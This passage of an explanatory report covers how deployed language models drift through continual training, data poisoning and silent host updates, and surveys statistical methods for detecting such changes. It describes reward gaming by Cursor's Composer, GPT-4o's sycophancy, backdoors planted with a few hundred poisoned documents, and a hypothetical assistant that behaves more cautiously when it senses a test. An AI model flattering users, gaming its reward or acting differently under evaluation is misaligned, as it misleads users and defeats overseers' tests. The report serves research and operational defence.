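Here θ is all the weights, L is the model's error on the current batch, ∇L is how that error changes as each weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. A batch containing a false ticket can shift nearly every weight slightly. The next batch starts from the shifted weights, so its step also changes slightly. Subtracting the steps that involved the 40 false tickets would therefore not give the company the model it would have got by training on only the other 49,960.

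The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) draws the same contrast, and argues that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The company could train the model on the correct procedure, but that may only make the false answer rarer. The dependable remedy is to restore the weights saved before the fine-tuning, if the company kept them, and retrain without the bad tickets. Until the retraining is finished, the assistant loses whatever it usefully learned from the other tickets.

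### How often deployed assistants learn from their users

Most weight updates are periodic. A provider collects examples, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes repeated work on Copilot's code completion models, guided by developer feedback, which seems to be the same practice.

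A provider can also train on user ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can supply part of the score. The provider still releases the result as a new version, so training on ratings doesn't necessarily make the model change more often.

In continual learning, a model's weights change while people are using it, with no separate release. The Oxford piece said in January 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's deployed models learned nothing from their conversations until the next version. It also said that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most capable models.

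Among well-documented products, the code editor Cursor comes closest to continuously updating a model's weights from user feedback. Cursor trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on the suggestions that users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for Composer, the company's model for larger programming tasks. Daily Dose of Data Science dates that account to March 2026.

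Each training round for Cursor's Composer model starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions. Cursor turns these into scores, for example by checking whether a user kept an edit or sent an annoyed follow-up. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it if it passes. A round takes about five hours. Cursor reported modest gains from a live trial of Composer 1.5, in which edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent.

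The method also taught Composer two bad habits. Cursor had been leaving failed tool calls out of the training data, so a broken call never lowered the score, and Composer began producing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also began asking more clarifying questions and editing less, which looked more like good behaviour. Part of the score depended on the code it wrote, while asking a question carried no risk of a penalty. Staff noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the scoring.

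Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they want their work done. That holds only if the score reflects what users need. Whether someone keeps code is fairly good evidence of whether it works. But a customer of the accounting company who gets a short answer about moving her licence may click thumbs-up immediately and discover a week later that her records are gone.

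### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o went wrong in roughly this way. The company released it in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI called this sycophancy and acknowledged that it could be a safety problem for people who rely on ChatGPT emotionally or ask it about their mental health.

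The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the fuller account on 2 May, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the memory feature made the flattery worse.

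A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

R = (1 − w)q + wu

where q is its quality according to the main signal, u is how much users like it, and w is the weight given to their liking. An honest answer has q = 0.9 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.7 and u = 0.8. The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. If w starts at 0.3 and each of two changes raises it by 0.07, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead. Both together bring w to 0.44, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing the two changes separately would not reveal this.

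OpenAI had tested the combined update too, using the checks in this table.

| Check before release | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No release test measured sycophancy |
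| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off; some worried about its tone and style |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |

The expert testers had not specifically flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on two sets of good numbers over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

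The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to get. If people reward flattery, training on their clicks makes the model flatter them more, and a trial that counts clicks then shows an improvement. The testers' impressions did not depend on clicks, which is a good reason to take such impressions seriously even when they are vague.

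By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Neither account gives a measure of how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people this affected.

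OpenAI then changed its release process. It said problems with behaviour, such as false claims, deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the user trial looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected it to be subtle, and it included little detail in the release notes about what had changed. It promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

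### From hostile users to poisoned training data

Unlike GPT-4o's users, some users of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, set out to damage it. Within 24 hours Tay was posting offensive messages, which Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", PCWorld reported. Lee did not explain how the attack worked, but many people thought that users had told Tay to repeat phrases and that it then added them to its vocabulary. The incident shows that strangers will try to corrupt a system that learns from them in public, but it is poor evidence of how easily they can change a modern model's weights.

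An attacker can also attack a model through its original training text, much of which comes from the public web. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, or 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far less poisoned data can be enough. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger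 phrase, a fairly harmless behaviour that the team could measure without further training.

Training on 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor reliably at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which may dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out.

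Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, however. In 161 runs, *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to make hidden tool calls. No run produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) was enough to get past refusals more than 90 per cent of the time. The number an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour,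 but adding clean data doesn't seem to raise it much.

Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted text. The relative loss Δ grew with the poisoned share ε, approximately as

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here dilution does help, since a smaller share does less damage. It also means that a provider watching overall quality would probably miss a backdoor, because 250 documents are too small a share to lower the score noticeably. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor attackers would, so applying their curve to such a tiny one is an extrapolation.

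### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

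Results from 2026 differ on whether further training on clean data removes planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. *Thought-Transfer* planted a harmful pattern of reasoning in a model with 14 billion weights, and the pattern remained after three more passes through an equal amount of clean data.

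Model size has no consistent effect on poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted public comments to make models prefer one name over another. After ordinary instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. In contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors that make an assistant take a harmful action worked more often in larger models, up to 4 billion weights, the largest size the team could afford to test. These backdoors also survived a full course of clean training. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor was far weaker, though that result comes from a single run.

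A general preference and an action tied to a trigger are different things to learn, which may explain the conflict. All of these studies used models much smaller than those behind leading assistants. An operator can't assume that a provider's later training has removed the effects of any poisoned early data, but the evidence also doesn't show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial assistant. An attacker would first have to get the pages past the provider's filters and into the training set, which Anthropic considers harder than writing them.

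For assistants that can take actions, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before it runs, limiting the assistant's permissions and asking a person to confirm risky steps. These measures work regardless of the trigger, and an operator can use them without access to the model's training data.

### Lost skills and weaker refusals

Even without an attacker, training can damage a model. A model stores all its skills in the same weights, so learning a new task can overwrite an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a simple example, a model has a single weight w. Its error is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1. Training only on the new task then moves w to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both equally would set w to 2, with an error of 1 on each.

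A real model has billions of weights, often enough for both tasks, but training only on new data does nothing to protect the old skill. If the accounting company fine-tunes its model only on tickets about this year's software, the assistant may get worse at helping customers who still use an older version. Mixing in older tickets reduces the risk, but only for the skills someone remembered to include.

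Refusing harmful requests is one of the behaviours a model can lose. According to the Oxford piece, the weights that make a model safe are not separate from those that make it capable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues stated the problem in the title of a 2023 paper that Souly and colleagues cite: *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* This is plausibly because ordinary training examples nearly always show the model doing what someone asked. The company's tickets contain thousands of helpful replies and hardly any refusals, so training on them rewards compliance.

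The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Their models kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent, even after training on up to 100,000 harmless examples. But every dataset also contained harmful questions with proper refusals, as many as there were poisoned examples. This suggests that refusals can survive fine-tuning if the data includes some, but the experiments did not test what happens when a company trains only on its own tickets.

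In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, preference training switched off a backdoor. Later training can erase a planted behaviour, but it may erase a safety behaviour from an earlier stage just as easily.

### When a safety evaluation goes out of date

The Oxford piece bases its main argument on this possibility. An evaluator tests a model M and writes a report on it, which describes the model people are using as long as the weights stay fixed. If the model keeps learning, users get M′, then M″, and the report gradually comes to describe a model that nobody uses any more.

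Its example is an imaginary programming assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. It becomes better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. Other users, most with honest reasons, object when it refuses requests. If the assistant learns from what satisfies people, it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than at other times.

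If a model's weights keep changing after release, investigators would struggle to tell whether the original training or later learning was responsible for an accident. A version number would no longer identify one model, and laws that separate development from deployment would be harder to apply.

The argument is based on how training works, and the piece includes no measurements of how fast a model would drift. Composer gives the argument some support, because its rate of editing fell through ordinary use and a flaw in the scoring, with no attacker and no decision by staff, much as the imaginary assistant comes to refuse less. The piece probably overstates how long a test of a fixed model stays valid, because Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 changed the answers users got without changing the weights.

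### Retesting, limits on change and removable parts

Retesting at fixed intervals works less well the more often the model changes. A model updated every five hours goes through about 34 versions in a week, so a weekly test would examine only one of them. If the accounting company used such a model and a fault appeared just after a test, the assistant could answer 140,000 questions before the next test.

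Cursor avoids that gap by testing each version before release, but its tests must fit into a five-hour round, which rules out weeks of probing by outside experts. Frequent testing also misses any problem the tests don't measure. None of OpenAI's April 2025 tests measured sycophancy, so running them more often would not have detected it. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so more tests of that kind would not have revealed the backdoor either. Test conversations also need to stay out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

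A provider could instead limit how far the model may move from the version it tested, and run a full evaluation whenever it crosses the limit. The difficulty is deciding what to measure. For a small change d in the weights, a behaviour f changes by about

f(θ + d) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f(θ) · d

so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Imagine a model with two weights, whose tendency to refuse depends strongly on the first (∇f = 10) and weakly on the second (∇f = 0.1). Moving the first weight by 0.5 changes the refusal score by 5, while moving the second by 10 changes it by only 1. A rule that no change may exceed a length of 1 would allow the first and block the second.

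Other summary figures can mislead in the same way. In *SilentCall*, four training runs with the same mix of data finished with almost identical error (within 0.007 of one another), but the backdoor worked 23 per cent of the time in one run and 99.7 per cent in another.

Limiting changes in the model's behaviour makes more sense than limiting changes in its weights. For instance, the provider can require the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests to stay close to the original. It has to compare each release with the version that passed the full evaluation. If each release were compared with the previous one and allowed to lose half a percentage point, the refusal rate of a model updated every five hours could fall by more than 16 points in a week without any release failing the check.

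The third response is to store what the model learns separately from its original weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The accounting company could train an adapter on its tickets and switch it off to return to the original model, which largely solves the problem of removal. If the company trains one adapter for each product, it can also withdraw a bad one without losing the others.

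However, someone still has to notice that an adapter is bad. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared clean adapters with ones that carried a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed between 94.5 and 96.8 per cent however many poisoned examples the adapter had learned from, so the standard accuracy figures didn't reveal the attack. An adapter can also change the model's behaviour while the main model's weights are frozen. For example, an adapter trained on thousands of compliant replies could weaken refusals without altering any of the weights from the original safety training.

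The Oxford piece also proposes monitoring the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and checking after each update that they still work. This could reveal damage before it shows in the model's answers, but the piece acknowledges that the tools for tracking these mechanisms through training are not yet mature.

For the accounting company, the simplest protection is to train less. Prices, menu names and licence procedures change often and belong in the knowledge base, where staff can correct them in minutes. Fine-tuning is better suited to things that rarely change, such as answer format or how the assistant asks for a version number. If the company trains an adapter, it should keep an exact list of the tickets used, so that it can retrain without any that turn out to be false.

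## Detecting that a hosted model has changed

An operator using a hosted model sees only the model's answers, so it has to work out from them whether the provider has changed anything, even if it has pinned a version.

Ordinary monitoring seldom detects a model change, because the changed model usually still answers promptly and without an error message. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to list non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally ignores this instruction, and the problem continues for weeks before falling satisfaction scores reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that operators take between a day and several weeks to notice such changes, and recommends monitoring the distribution of answers as well as the error rate.

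### The question as a statistical test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the problem as a comparison of two distributions. For a fixed set of prompts, P is the distribution of answers the endpoint gave at an earlier date, and Q is the distribution it gives now. The test asks whether the answers collected in the two periods are compatible with

P = Q

The operator collects reference answers while the assistant is working well, collects new answers later, and measures the difference between the two sets as a single number. The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5 per cent, the difference counts as a detected change. That level is also the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of real changes it detects.

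A 5 per cent significance level is far too loose for frequent checks, because an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a continuous search for the moment of change, in which the operator trades false alarms against delay in detection. A stricter threshold wastes less staff time, but a bad model then answers customers for longer before staff find out.

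### Why an unchanged model gives varying answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99 per cent at 0.2. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the token with the highest score.

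Answers can vary even then, because the scores fluctuate. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, but adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.01. Chips process many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch's size can change the order of additions. Successive requests may also go to machines with different chips or software.

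In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks in August 2025. The probabilities of the first token in its reply fluctuated around a steady average, so a monitor that expected identical probabilities would have reported a change almost every time.

### Comparing whole answers

Model equality testing needs only the text of the answers. For two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token or character. If k is that count, the distance between the old and new answers is

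D = (average k among old answers) + (average k among new answers) − 2 × (average k between old and new)

If every old answer is "cat" and every new one is "cot", the averages are 3, 3 and 2, so D is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If all the answers are "cat", D is 0.

The software can use a permutation test to check whether a given D is unusually large. It pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" carry no information, so the real D should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which D is at least as large as the real one. The test does not require a theory of how a model's answers vary.

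Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models by having them continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With ten continuations per passage and a 5 per cent significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect quantized models and models that add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text. It had much less power to detect a milder loss of precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

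The same test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through a small training set, even when the set contained computer code and the test passages came from an encyclopaedia. Training in one area evidently shifts a model's output in others, so an operator can look for a change without guessing which subject it affects.

In summer 2024 the team applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven differed from the published weights, some as much as a completely different model would. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Azure's and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. This comparison can't show that a host changed a model after launch, because the host may have served an altered copy from the start.

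*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead measures features of the text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. It compares each feature in old and new texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The result is easier to interpret because an operator can see from it that answers have become more cheerful or more repetitive.

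Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing the level by the number of features, and so testing each at 0.25 per cent, brings the overall chance back to about 5 per cent. The method also needs a lot of text. Dima and colleagues generated 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model they tested, along with news stories and tweets. They mostly compared different models, and a small update to one model would be harder to detect.

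### Reading the first token's probabilities

Along with the text of an answer, some endpoints return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, for the few most likely tokens. A token with a 50 per cent chance has a log probability of −0.69.

Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 leading candidates. They repeat the request N times in each period. A candidate near the bottom of the list may be missing from some replies. In that case they fill in the lowest value from the same reply, since the missing token's true value can't be any higher. They then average each token's log probability over each period and calculate

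S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(old) − ā_i(new)|

where n is the number of different tokens and ā_i is the average for token i. Suppose the averages for three tokens were −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 last week and are −0.53, −1.52 and −2.34 this week. The differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.04, so S is 0.05. A permutation test, which shuffles the 2N replies between the two periods, then shows whether 0.05 is more than the endpoint's usual fluctuation.

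In this example, the leading token's probability has fallen from 60.7 to 58.9 per cent. An operator that could see only the chosen tokens would need roughly 12,000 replies from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 per cent significance level. Ten replies with log probabilities may be enough if those probabilities usually fluctuate little.

Limited access to log probabilities is the obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts and models, but only 23 per cent of them returned log probabilities.

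### Watching prompts where two tokens tie

An operator can detect small shifts in a model's token probabilities even when the endpoint returns only text, by using prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs and published a method based on them in February 2026.

Suppose only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by a gap g. The probability of the leading token is then

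p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

When two tokens tie, g is 0 and each appears half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05, its share rises to 99.3 per cent at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 51.2 per cent at a temperature of 1. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature, because the model already picks the leading token practically every time.

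The strength of the signal in one answer, compared with the noise from random choice, follows from the same quantities. For two tokens and a small change d in the gap, the formula of Chauvin and colleagues reduces to

(signal/noise)² = p(1 − p)d² / T²

Lowering the temperature T strengthens the signal without limit at a tie, because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², and the signal disappears.

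Rounding gives some tokens identical scores, though exact ties should otherwise be extremely rare. Fluctuations between requests can also change which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first. To find prompts whose top tokens are tied or nearly tied, the software sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five of these prompts. Each later check sends the same five prompts three times each.

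With 1,000 candidate prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73 per cent of 131 endpoints. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so an operator has to search again after each confirmed change. The method also needs a temperature at or near zero, so it may be of little use on future models from Google and Anthropic, which are withdrawing that setting.

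### False alarms from three answers

Suppose a prompt has two tied tokens, A and B, and the model hasn't changed. The chance that three answers are all A is 1/8, and the chance that they are all B is also 1/8. An unchanged model therefore shows only one of its two tokens

2 × (1/2)³ = 25 per cent

of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76 per cent

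A daily monitor that raised an alarm whenever a token went missing would be wrong on about 17 days out of 23.

For each prompt, Chauvin and colleagues calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new share. They then average the distances across prompts. If the reference answers split evenly between two tokens, three new answers that split two to one give a distance of 0.17, and three identical answers give 0.5. An unchanged model averages 0.25. A model that has settled on one of the tied tokens always scores 0.5, and one that has switched to a third token scores 1. An unchanged model would average 0.5 over five prompts only if every prompt gave three identical answers on the same day, which happens about once in 1,000 checks if the prompts are independent.

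Results from different prompts may not be independent, because heavy load on the provider's servers could shift several at once. The team therefore also required a change to last. In its field study, it counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

An operator could instead keep a running total, a method called CUSUM that Chauvin and colleagues suggested in their earlier paper but didn't test:

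C_today = max(0, C_yesterday + x − 0.375)

Here x is the day's average distance, and 0.375 is halfway between the expected values for an unchanged model and a collapsed one. On a typical day without a change, the total falls towards zero. After a collapse it rises by 0.125 a day, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off on the fourth day. A larger change would trigger it sooner. Asking each prompt ten times a day would also help, because it would cut the chance of a one-sided result from 25 to 0.2 per cent, but it would cost a little over three times as much.

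### Accuracy and cost

The trials measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly picked result from a changed model has a higher score than a randomly picked result from an unchanged one, counting ties as half. Suppose two changed models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unchanged ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The changed model has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

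For the 2025 trial, Chauvin and colleagues altered each of five small open-weight models in 58 ways, by fine-tuning them, training adapters, deleting weights or adding random noise. The changes ranged from barely perceptible to severe. They compared their method with equality testing and with a small benchmark of 100 algebra questions from a multiple-choice exam for AI models. The border-input trial used nine models and a wider range of changes, so its figures aren't directly comparable. Costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's price.

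| Method | Trial | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Equality testing | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Border inputs | 2026 | About 0.9 | $2.2 |
| Equality testing at temperature 0 | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |

The algebra questions cost more than 2,000 times as much as log probabilities. The gain in accuracy from using log probabilities is less certain than the saving, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.864 to 0.958 for log probabilities and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions).

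Equality testing looks worse here than in the original tests because many of these changes were far smaller than quantization. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted weights, log probabilities reliably revealed the loss of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions could reliably reveal a loss only when it reached about one weight in 16, and equality testing only when it reached half the weights. Setting the temperature to 0 seems to have greatly improved equality testing, though it still cost 30 times as much as border inputs.

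The $0.14 and $2.2 figures differ partly because they cover different numbers of requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, $0.14 a year pays for one log-probability request an hour, so collecting the ten replies used in each test takes ten hours. The $2.2 pays for all 15 requests of a border-input check every hour. Ten log-probability requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year. Either sum is trivial for a company that answers 20,000 questions a day, so the choice between the methods depends more on access to log probabilities than on price.

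Changes made by training adapters were the hardest to detect. In one of the small models, a single step of adapter training moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The AUC figures average over easy and hard cases, and they don't determine what threshold should trigger an alarm.

No model in either trial had more than 9 billion weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models, including the current commercial models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its method is for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. The software asks a model to pick an item, such as a number or colour, from a short list. Models pick some items more often than others, even when told to choose at random. The software asks each of five questions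 50 times and compares how often each item is picked with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint.

The team calculated detailed success rates for four of the 16 models. For each, the test correctly distinguished the genuine model from 15 substitutes more than 99.5 per cent of the time, at a cost of between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. Replacing one model with another is a much larger change than a step of fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that the method would catch a subtle update. The test does give an operator a cheap way to check for substitution without log probabilities.

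### What continuous monitoring has found

Writers on AI operations often say that hosted models change all the time under fixed names. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that providers update weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the endpoint. *Evaluation Blindness* uses developers' complaints about GPT-4 in March 2023 as its standard example of a silent update. But complaints are weak evidence, and the 2023 tests of GPT-4 compared two openly labelled versions.

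The log-probability study provides better evidence. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months in 2025 and compared each day's replies with those of the day before. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint watched for a year, or two for six months each.

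| Company | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
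| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A host can change how it serves a model even when the model's weights are public. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven companies, which mainly host open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

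No changes were detected in the OpenAI endpoints tested, which include the dated August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If changes arrived at random at a rate of r a year per endpoint, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years would be exp(−6.9r), which falls to 5 per cent when r is 0.43. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with more than about one large change per endpoint every two years. This calculation treats the 19 endpoints as independent, although they probably share software. The strict threshold would also have missed small changes.

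No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers' questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 suspected changes are duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

The border-input study was shorter and found changes more often. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-weight one. An operator that read the changelog would have learned this without running any test. Two more changes may have a similar explanation.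 Both affected a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected to a newer version a few days earlier, though these two endpoints belonged to other companies.

Based on these results, an operator using an open-weight model through an outside host should expect roughly one or two noticeable changes a year, and more from some hosts. An operator using OpenAI directly has much less reason to suspect a change. The results don't support the claim that pinned models change constantly. They also don't extend to Claude, because Anthropic wasn't among the ten companies in the larger study. For the same reason, that study couldn't have detected Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025, although it was running at the time.

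### What an alarm leaves unanswered

None of these methods can show whether a change is harmful. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems (R² = 0.392). An alarm therefore gives operators a reason to rerun their own tests, which can measure harm.

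The cause also remains unknown, because a new model, a hidden instruction and a different type of chip can all shift the same probabilities. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes to the settings could make an unchanged model fail their test, and that the effect varied greatly between models. If the accounting company gets an alarm, it should first check that its own monitoring software still sends exactly the same request.

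A test that finds no change doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied equality testing to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the test. Checks on the first token have a more specific weakness. If a provider shortened answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, the first token might stay exactly the same. For the accounting company, that could remove the backup step from an answer without triggering the monitor.

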